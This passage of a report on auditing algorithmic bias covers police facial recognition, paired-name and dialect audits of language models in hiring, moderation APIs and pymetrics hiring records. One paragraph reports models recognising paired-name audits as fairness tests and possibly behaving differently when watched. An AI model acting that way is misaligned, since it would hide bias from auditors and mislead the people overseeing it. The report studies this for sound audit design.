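|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches, but the software missed 8 percent of the people it should have found, and it missed Black people most often. The laboratory tested only 60 Black women, searching for each about ten times, so a few faces could have produced many of the false matches.

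A false match puts people already in the database at risk, because they may appear on a list of suspects. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every match. The laboratory did not test those checks, and Grother and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to compare faces varied widely and was sometimes poor.

The Home Office also reports that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches. At a threshold of 0.9 it did so in 92 percent, which implies that police use a lower threshold. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police had known about the bias for more than a year and had successfully lobbied to use the system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.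 The ICO, the data-protection regulator, had heard about the bias only the week before it responded with its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The vendor is only partly responsible for the errors. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated its software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm that it says police can use without significant differences between groups.

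### Live cameras in Essex

Essex Police uses cameras on vans to look for people on a watchlist as they walk past. University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to take part in a test during one of these deployments, and the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. The software and task differed from those in the database test, but the result shows that a near-perfect score on good photographs may reveal little about performance in the street.

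Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups. Essex Police described this as potential bias in the "positive identification rate", which suggests a difference in correct identifications rather than false alarms. If the cameras recognise Black people more reliably, a Black person on the watchlist is more likely to be stopped than someone of another ethnic group listed for the same offence.

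Da Costa's *Essex Police Pauses Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias Concerns* reports that a National Physical Laboratory test of Corsight's software found no such bias. The two tests used different methods, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A field test with fewer than 200 people also can't give precise rates for each group. Essex Police paused the cameras in 2026 and says it believes an update to the algorithm has corrected the problem. To verify that, researchers would need to repeat the Cambridge test with the updated software, preferably with more people and at several locations.

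## Testing language models with inputs that differ in one feature

Auditors test language models with paired inputs, sending each job application twice with only the name or another feature changed. If nothing else differs, a consistent difference in the outputs must come from that feature. Auditors use this method because nobody can say for certain which of 1,000 applicants deserved an interview, so no test set can show how often a model misjudges them. Audits of speech recognition and face analysis, by contrast, depend on a known right answer.

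### Choosing what to change

A name is useful only if the model associates it with the group the auditor intends. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, took names from North Carolina's voter file and trained a statistical model to estimate race and gender from them. For each of eight combinations of race and gender, they kept the 20 full names with the clearest association. They then asked the audited language models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. Without such a check, an auditor who finds no gap between groups can't tell whether the model ignored the applicant's race or failed to infer it from the name.

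Names also differ in how common they are and what social class they suggest. Using many names reduces the influence of any one. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups, and gives men and women of the same racial group the same surnames, so surnames can't produce a gender gap.

The rest of the application has to stay the same, which takes more work than replacing the name at the top. Gaebler and colleagues also changed pronouns and titles, removed mentions of husbands and wives, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, because a women's college would contradict a man's name. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran describe nearly making a mistake of this kind. When they reworded their instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants on a five-point scale.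 But in that part of the test, the Black and white names were on different applications. When they compared the same applications, the gap fell to 0.01 points.

Comparing two names can also miss an effect that both share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds a control résumé with no name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none.

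### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 pairs of résumés. Version A has a white-sounding name and version B a Black-sounding one.

| | Model advances B | Model rejects B |
|---|---|---|
| **Model advances A** | 600 | 55 |
| **Model rejects A** | 25 | 320 |

The model advances version A 655 times and version B 625 times, a difference of 3 percentage points. The 920 pairs in which both versions got the same decision don't show which name did better. The evidence is in the other 80. If the name made no difference, these should split about evenly, like 80 coin tosses, but they split 55 to 25. McNemar's test measures how unlikely such a split is. With *b* for the pairs in which only A advances and *c* for those in which only B does:

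χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (55 − 25)² / (55 + 25) = 900 / 80 = 11.25

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, and a result of 11.25 would occur less than 0.1 percent of the time. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives a slightly more cautious result of 10.5. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.3 to 4.7 points.

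Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had put the two kinds of name on unrelated résumés and got the same totals, 655 and 625 out of 1,000, a gap this large would arise by chance about 16 percent of the time.

A gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance can still be small by legal standards. The impact ratio here is 62.5 / 65.5, or 0.95, well above 0.8, the level below which a ratio is a warning sign under US guidance.

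### How many repeats to run

Language models pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Many auditors set it to zero to get the same answer every time, as Gao, Jiang and Yan did in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). Vohra and Ravikiran warn that this doesn't always work, because some services add randomness that the customer can't switch off.

If a model advances a borderline applicant 70 percent of the time, two identical copies of the application will get different decisions 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). These random differences are equally likely to favour either version of an application, so they don't create a false gap on average, but they can hide a real one. An auditor can measure how common they are by sending some applications twice unchanged.

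To measure the average gap across many applicants, an auditor should usually spend a fixed budget on testing more applications rather than repeating the same ones. Each new application averages out both the model's randomness and the differences between applicants, while a repeat averages out only the randomness. Running each version once may therefore be enough. But the auditor needs about 100 runs to estimate how often the model would advance one applicant to within 10 percentage points.

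Some researchers repeat each request a few times and use the most common answer, as Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) did with five runs in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. For the borderline applicant above, five runs would reduce the disagreement between identical copies only from 42 to 27 percent. The auditor also can't count repeats as extra pairs in McNemar's test, which assumes independent pairs.

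### What the résumé studies found

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested résumé ranking with three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar the texts are. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10 percent of résumés most similar to each description. If names made no difference, each group would make up an equal share of those selected.

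The researchers ran 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Male names had an advantage in 51.9 percent and female names in 11.1 percent. White men did better than Black men in all 27. These are percentages of tests, not applicants, so they don't show how large the advantage was. The 8.6 percent also can't be a simple share of the 27 tests, because two tests would be 7.4 percent and three would be 11.1 percent.

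The race result depended on how common the names were. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they used equally common names instead, Black names had the advantage in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent. The models may have been reacting partly to how common a name was, not just to race. A Black applicant with an uncommon name would lose out either way, but a vendor would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

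Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a different task. They obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to rate each version from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants, though the racial gaps were smaller for Mistral's models.

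The largest test used 24,024 pairs of applicants for each of 14 models. Gao and colleagues gave each model a real job posting and an invented candidate, and asked for a one-word decision on whether to call the candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose to call candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two more favoured them by about 0.4 points, but those results aren't significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women.

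Gao and colleagues think newer training methods first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but one model is weak evidence about 2023 models in general. Gaebler and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, possibly a different version, and found that it rated minority applicants higher.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names, a difference barely distinguishable from chance.

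A finding of no gap is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial gaps to their triage rankings. Their analysis measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish the smallest added gaps from zero. With more data in hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty against Black names as large as one an earlier study of charitable aid had reported for Asian names. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

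Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues. Both studies included Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, which Gao and colleagues found favoured Black names by 1.04 points. The average gap across the five models in Vohra and Ravikiran's later study was only 0.2 points, and the data ruled out an average gap of much more than half a point. But one of the models could still have a larger gap than the average. Vohra and Ravikiran also used only 12 basic résumés, while Gao and colleagues used about 6,000 job postings.

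### Changing the dialect instead of the name

Dialect can suggest a person's race even when the text doesn't mention it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a technique in which people judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They used an existing collection of 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard American English, such as "they be feelin too real" with "they feel too real". They measured how likely 12 models were to describe the writer with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

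The models associated African American English with more negative words and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they chose conviction for 68.7 percent of the African American English texts and 62.1 percent of the standard ones. When Hofmann and colleagues asked how to sentence a convicted murderer, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of the African American English texts and 22.8 percent of the standard ones. These results combine the matched pairs with a second set of tweets whose meanings did not match. Differences in topic may therefore explain part of the gaps, although the two sets gave similar results overall.

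The same models were much more positive when the prompt named African Americans explicitly. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all the words most closely associated with the group were favourable. An auditor who tested only explicit mentions of race could therefore have reported that these models had no problem.

Later studies have found dialect effects in newer models. Kondapally and colleagues used the same 2,019 pairs to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. All three rated the standard English tweets higher on positive traits such as intelligence and lower on most negative ones. The gaps were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately, and larger when they were given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52 percent larger.

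Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, separated the effects of race and dialect prestige. They took 260 pairs from the same collection of tweets, added versions in two kinds of Nigerian English and measured how ten models described the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige in Nigeria than Pidgin, did better than standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became closer. The researchers used a language model to produce the Nigerian sentences. Two native speakers checked them, but the sentences may not represent how Nigerians write.

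Dialect pairs are harder to match than name pairs, because translating a sentence can also change its tone or meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) therefore uses two African American English versions of each post, the original and one translated back from standard English. It counts only posts where a model gives both versions the same label (positive or negative, for example). Depending on the model, 13 to 48 percent of those posts got a different label in standard English. This is good evidence that dialect affects the output, although a changed label isn't necessarily a less favourable one.

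### Why the results conflict

The choice of model explains some of the conflict. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the small Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no significant gap. A model can also change while keeping the same name. Facchini (2026) found this in *Auditing a Moving Target* when he repeated an audit of startup funding decisions after a year. But differences between models can't explain all of the conflict. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier studies that gave résumés to the same version of ChatGPT, where one found extensive racial and gender bias and the other found neither.

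Results also depend on the task. An embedding model that measures similarity between texts may react to a name differently from a chatbot that rates an applicant. Kondapally and colleagues found a larger dialect gap when texts appeared side by side, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no sign that ranking candidates side by side produced a penalty based on names. These findings are compatible, because developers may have trained models to treat names equally but not dialects.

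The amount of realistic context can also change a result. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé to a name and job title, the share of tests favouring Black names rose from 8.6 to 33.3 percent. A name makes up much more of a two-line résumé than of a full application with an interview transcript.

Prompt wording had little effect in the two studies that tested it directly, although it is a common explanation for conflicting results. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their instructions four times, told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidance and replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, but the gaps changed only modestly. Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect from two rewordings. Both checks were narrow, covering one model in the first study and one kind of decision in the second. The order of candidates had a clearer effect. Models ranked the first candidate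 on the list 0.11 places higher on average, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic effect on rankings in that study.

A model may also behave differently because the request looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four applications that differed only in the candidate's name and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They also gave all four candidates the same rank every time. These ties don't prove that a bias was being masked, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. To make the test less obvious, the researchers gave the four candidates stronger or weaker qualifications, balanced across the groups. The models then volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2 percent of the time.

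Since a single setup can give a misleading answer, Vohra and Ravikiran recommend testing several formats and adding an artificial gap to confirm the method can detect one. Auditors should also use the kind of application and decision the tool will handle in practice.

### Auditing content-moderation products

Several companies sell services that score posts for hate speech, and websites use the scores to decide what to remove. Auditors can test these services in the same form that customers buy. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Perspective, a free service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Perspective's users included the *New York Times*.

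The researchers made more than five million queries in 2024. They used posts that people had already labelled, so they could measure how often the systems flagged harmless posts and how often they missed hateful ones. The table gives results for a set of mostly explicit hate speech and for a set in which the hate is often implicit, for example in stereotypes.

| Service | Explicit set: harmless posts flagged | Explicit set: hateful posts missed | Implicit set: harmless posts flagged | Implicit set: hateful posts missed |
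|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Results for particular groups were sometimes much worse than the average. On a third set of posts, partly written by AI, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful.

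These error rates depend on the human labels, which may be biased, and on whether the posts about each group were equally hard to judge. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran a paired-input test, in which they changed only the word for a group and compared the hate-speech scores. They conclude that the services often rely on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also tended to flag posts that argued against hate speech and posts in which people used reclaimed slurs about their own group.

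The services return scores, and the website chooses the threshold at which it will hide a post or send it to a moderator, so the vendor isn't responsible for every wrongly deleted post. The scores separated hateful from harmless posts better than the yes-or-no results did, which suggests that different thresholds would have prevented some errors. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that vendors give customers better guidance on choosing a threshold.

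Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, the subject of *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), so outsiders will soon be unable to check whether it has improved. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested Perspective, four newer moderation systems and four general-purpose language models on 300 posts. Each post contained one of three slurs and had been labelled by at least five members of the affected community. No system reliably matched the community's labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Giving the models definitions of reclaimed and hateful use changed their explanations more than their decisions.

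This test was partly unfair to the systems. The annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, which a system that sees only the text can't know. For some systems, Chance and Chang also counted any "unsafe" verdict as a judgement that the slur was hateful, although something else in the post might have triggered it. But moderation tools often have to judge a post without knowing who wrote it, so the errors could still affect real users.

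### Whether a model test describes an employer's tool

An employer could object that none of these résumé studies tested a tool that employers were using. As far as Gaebler and colleagues knew, the Texas district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants. Gao and colleagues gave the models a short structured profile and accepted only "yes" or "no". A commercial tool might remove names first, prompt the model about specific skills, combine its answer with other scores or leave the decision to a person. A company's own chatbot can behave differently in its app and through its API, so a hiring tool built by another company could differ even more from the underlying model.

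A 3-point gap in a bare model doesn't show that a tool built on it has the same gap, or even one in the same direction. The results do apply to a commercial product, since vendors such as OpenAI sell developers access to the bare model through an API. But the finding is about the model's vendor, and it would be wrong to accuse an employer of discrimination on that basis.

A company that builds a hiring tool can't assume that it has removed the underlying model's bias. Gaebler and colleagues could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately after removing names, pronouns and colleges, and hiding this information made little difference to the impact ratios for the real applicants. A person's dialect would also remain in an interview transcript or cover letter. Vohra and Ravikiran had the model return its decision as a command to other software, as is common in products, and this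 made no detectable difference to the results.

The company that built the tool can best answer the objection, because it can run the same paired test on the finished product, with its real prompts, filters and thresholds. This would cost little, and the company could let an outside team choose the applications. Outsiders can rarely run the test without the company's help. Wilson and Caliskan reported in 2024 that no external audit had tested AI résumé-screening tools for racial or gender bias, since most are proprietary and closed to outside review. An employer considering a tool could ask to submit paired applications during a trial and make the purchase depend on the results.

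Even then, the applicants would be invented. To find out how a tool has treated real applicants, researchers need the vendor's records. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained such records from one hiring company for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*.

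## Analysing a hiring vendor's real decisions

The company that shared its records was pymetrics, a US startup whose customers ask job applicants to play online games. The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. To build a model for a particular job, pymetrics has at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the games, then trains the model to distinguish them from other people in its database. The model recommends applicants who play like the staff. According to Bommasani and colleagues, employers are likely to reject the others without anyone considering their applications.

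### A vendor pays for its own audit

In March 2020 pymetrics commissioned an audit from a Northeastern University team led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson. The company promised employers that every model it released would satisfy the *four-fifths rule*, US guidance under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group pass rate. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team checked this promise.

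Pymetrics gave the auditors its source code, internal manuals and the completed work files for seven models. Before releasing a model, the company tested it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players with equal numbers from each racial group. The auditors confirmed that the code calculated the pass rates correctly and that the company did not use race or gender to train the models. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the data about current staff, but failed.

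The auditors found that a data scientist could upload a model without testing it. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered both safeguards reasonable and concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

The auditors agreed in advance not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or examine groups defined by both race and gender, such as Black women. They also did not study whether the games predict job performance, or how the models treated applicants after release. They warned that the reference group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. They thought the company's annual checks on real applicants were a reasonable safeguard, but had not audited them.

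### The impact ratio and the z-test

The *impact ratio* is one group's pass rate, *a*, divided by the pass rate of the most successful group, *b*:

impact ratio = *a* / *b*

When few people apply, the ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. If 7 of 10 white applicants pass and 5 of 10 Black applicants do, the ratio is 0.71, and two more Black applicants passing would close the gap. Auditors therefore also calculate how large the gap is compared with typical chance variation:

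*z* = (*b* − *a*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*m* + 1/*n*)]

Here *m* and *n* are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and *p* is the pass rate of both groups combined. If the groups had the same chance of passing, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5 percent of the time. Bommasani and colleagues count a position as having *adverse impact* on a group if the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96.

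The result can depend on whether the auditor calculates the ratio for each job or for all jobs together. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for each of two jobs.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Black-to-white ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 500 (50%) | 600 (60%) | 1.20 |
| Job B | 500 (50%) | 350 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 (50%) | 950 (47.5%) | 0.95 |

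Job B clearly has adverse impact on Black applicants, with a *z* of 6.8. (With only 30 applicants in each group, the same pass rates would give a *z* of 1.2, and chance could explain the gap.) The pooled figures give a ratio of 0.95 and a *z* of 1.6, so an auditor who saw only those would report no problem, even though the high pass rate in job A doesn't help a Black applicant who wanted job B.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose Black and white applicants both have a 70 percent pass rate for one job and a 30 percent pass rate for another. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants choose the first job and 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose the second, the pooled pass rates are 62 percent for white applicants and 38 percent for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.61.

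US guidance on employment tests applies the ratio to each job separately. Pooling data is still common, and even the official example for New York City's audit law appears to combine data from different employers.

### The vendor's averages

After the 2020 audit, researchers at pymetrics published their own analysis of real applicants. Across 52 jobs, the average ratio between Black and white candidates was 0.93. The researchers concluded that building models to reduce disparities works. But the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so some jobs probably fell below 0.8.

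Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, told HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, that the company's published audits had used aggregated data. She said the results for individual positions surprised her.

### Results for individual positions

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the scores and recommendations for 4,197,168 applications that 3.4 million people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, in industries from finance to warehousing.

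Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was 0.90, which agrees with the company's earlier finding. The results for individual positions were different.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
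| Pooled ratio to white applicants | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if pass rates there had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 10.6 percent is a share of the 772 positions the researchers could test for this group, not of all 1,746. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They also made the significance test stricter, because testing hundreds of positions at the usual level produces many false alarms. Without that correction, 136 positions would have counted as having an adverse impact on Black applicants.

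In the paper, 25.9 percent of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the system discriminated against their group, and 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary from the university's AI institute, gives 26 percent as the share of applicants rather than applications. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, has a similar figure in the headline. Most of the Black applicants who applied to these positions would have received the same recommendation if pass rates had been equal. The 11,513 lost recommendations are about 7 percent of all applications from Black applicants, which is a better measure of the harm.

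Disparities by gender alone were rare, and only 17 positions had an adverse impact on women. But Black women sent 44 percent of their applications to positions that had an adverse impact on them relative to the most successful combination of race and gender. The 2020 auditors had agreed not to examine such combinations.

The results don't necessarily contradict the 2020 audit. A model can satisfy the four-fifths rule on a balanced group of earlier players and fail it on the people who apply for one job in one city, who may play the games differently. Wilson and colleagues had warned about this weakness, but Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether it caused the disparities. They don't report whether the company's annual checks caught any of the 82 positions. Some of those models may have been in use for only a few months before pymetrics replaced them.

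### Rejection by many employers at once

About 534,000 people applied for more than one position through pymetrics. Of those who applied for four, 10 percent received no recommendation, compared with 4 percent of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten.

Some people will be unlucky everywhere even if every decision is independent of the others. Suppose three employers reject 40, 50 and 60 percent of applicants. If the decisions are independent, the share of people rejected by all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12 percent. If the employers tend to reject the same people, it could be as high as 40 percent. In general, for *k* employers with pass rates *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the baseline is:

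share rejected by all = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If the decisions were independent, about 3 percent of people would be rejected from all four positions at that rate, but 10 percent were. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the baseline from the actual rates for the positions each person chose, and the observed rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

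One likely reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days. Someone who plays badly once takes the same results into every application during that time, and different models may weigh them in similar ways. In a few cases the model itself was the same, since employers shared 42 of the models.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to the share expected if employers decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

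This comparison probably overstates the vendor's role. The earlier experiment used equally appealing résumés, whereas real applicants differ in how well they suit the jobs they want. Even recruiters working separately might reject many of the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

The researchers also tested whether the people rejected everywhere had applied for the wrong jobs. At their request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 models, which gave usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each person. But nobody applies for every job. When the researchers restricted each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had faced, it took 25 applications to reduce the chance of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

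In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people from work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90 different ones. The choice of algorithm affects who those ten are, but not how many. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when every decision comes from one algorithm.

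Their argument holds when the number of jobs is fixed, and it is a good reason not to blame pymetrics for overall unemployment, but it is less reassuring about how the harm is distributed. If the same people are rejected each time they look for work, they may be unemployed for long periods, which does more damage than several short ones. It is impossible to tell from the records whether this happened, because they cover only one vendor and list its recommendations, not who was hired.

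### Missing data and a disputed test

Nearly 60 percent of the applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the harm, since they could not test positions with too few responses or count affected applicants who had not stated their race. However, if people who state their race perform differently from those who don't, the ratio for a given position could be wrong in either direction. The company had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75 percent of players completed its demographic survey, a much higher response rate than in this data.

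The US standard doesn't fit all the data. Only 16 percent of applicants said they lived in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Some employers also used the recommendations to divide applicants into three or five levels, so the researchers' two categories simplify what employers saw.

The records end in December 2022, four months after another company acquired pymetrics, so they can't show how the product treats applicants now. They also don't show how other vendors' tools behave, especially those that read résumés instead of scoring games.

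Lawyers and researchers also disagree about what the impact ratio proves. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation but isn't enough to prove illegal discrimination. An employer can defend a test that measures something the job requires, unless another test would serve the same need with less adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not judge either point, because they had no data on how well the recommended applicants performed and could not see whether pymetrics had fairer models. A 2025 executive order has also made it unclear how far the US government will keep enforcing adverse impact law.

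The 0.8 cut-off can miss a large gap in pass rates and flag a small one. If 95 percent of white applicants and 80 percent of Black applicants pass a test, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the cut-off, even though Black applicants fail four times as often. If 10 and 7 percent pass, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the cut-off, but the gap is only 3 percentage points. As with error gaps, auditors should report each group's pass rate as well as the ratio.

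Equal pass rates don't prove that a test is fair. Wilson and colleagues note that focusing on the four-fifths rule may neglect other standards, such as whether scores predict job performance equally well for each group. If the games don't measure anything relevant to the job, rejected applicants of any race have a reasonable complaint.

### The terms of the two studies

Both studies depended on the company's cooperation, but on different terms.

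| | 2020 audit | Study of real decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by pymetrics | $104,465 to the university | None in the agreement |
| Material | Source code, manuals and seven models | Scores and recommendations for 4.2 million applications |
| Scope | Agreed in the contract | Researchers designed and interpreted the study |
| Company's review before publication | 30 days | 30 days |
| Company's control over the text | Could remove proprietary information | Could remove confidential information |

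Wilson and colleagues defend taking pymetrics' money by arguing that, if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them and universities would rely on unpaid work by graduate students. The team had pymetrics pay the university, not the auditors, and received all the money before delivering its findings. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' final report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, describes the payments as "up-front". This is misleading, because the contract between Northeastern University and pymetrics set three instalments, with the last due within 30 days after the project ended, but no payment depended on the result.

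The auditors were unusually open about the arrangement. On *Algorithm Audits*, a page about the team's work with companies, they published the contract, the budget, the final report and Wilson's agreement not to work for pymetrics' competitors. At the company's request, they removed the report's section on how pymetrics trains its models.

The limited scope was a bigger problem than the payment. The contract defined fairness as compliance with the four-fifths rule, and the auditors tested for that carefully. But the contract also allowed pymetrics to announce the audit in a press release and give the report to customers. An employer who heard that the product had "passed" could easily assume that someone had checked how it treated real applicants.

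The researchers who obtained the application records had more freedom. Under their agreement, pymetrics could require them to remove confidential information but could not otherwise edit or block the paper. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data, so pymetrics could have stopped the research earlier. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it within 24 hours of the end of the term. Their access ran until 31 December 2025, so other researchers can't check the analysis without new permission from the company.

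Neither study was external by Birhane and colleagues' definition, because both teams had contracts with the company. That definition seems too strict for the second study, whose researchers took no payment under the agreement, chose their own analysis and published results that the company had good reason to dislike.

### For and against cooperation

Outsiders would have had great difficulty getting this evidence any other way. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a study of 18 vendors of hiring assessments and reports that the industry rarely discloses its methods. An auditor using fake applicants could have tested a few positions at a time, but could not have seen what happened to millions of real applicants. Rerunning the sample of applicants through hundreds of models also required the company's help.

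Vendors decide whether to cooperate, and those that expect to do well may be more likely to agree. Results from pymetrics, which had advertised its efforts to remove bias, may therefore be better than those of vendors that refuse. A damaging paper can also discourage other companies from cooperating. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have this effect, and recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for large platforms.

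Researchers can sometimes get records from the deployer instead. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search for candidates with TalentClue's software. Men and women had almost identical results overall, but women's impact ratio for shortlisting in jobs with mid-range salaries was 0.786. Pooling had hidden a gap here too, though a ratio so close to 0.8 is weak evidence by itself.

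The vendor did not disclose how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates, and the agency's records did not show it either. The agency also had not recorded which candidates the software filtered out, or why its staff chose some of the rest. The auditors could therefore measure the gap but not establish whether the software or the staff had caused it. The pymetrics records, by contrast, contained the software's recommendations but not the employers' final decisions.

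### The company's response

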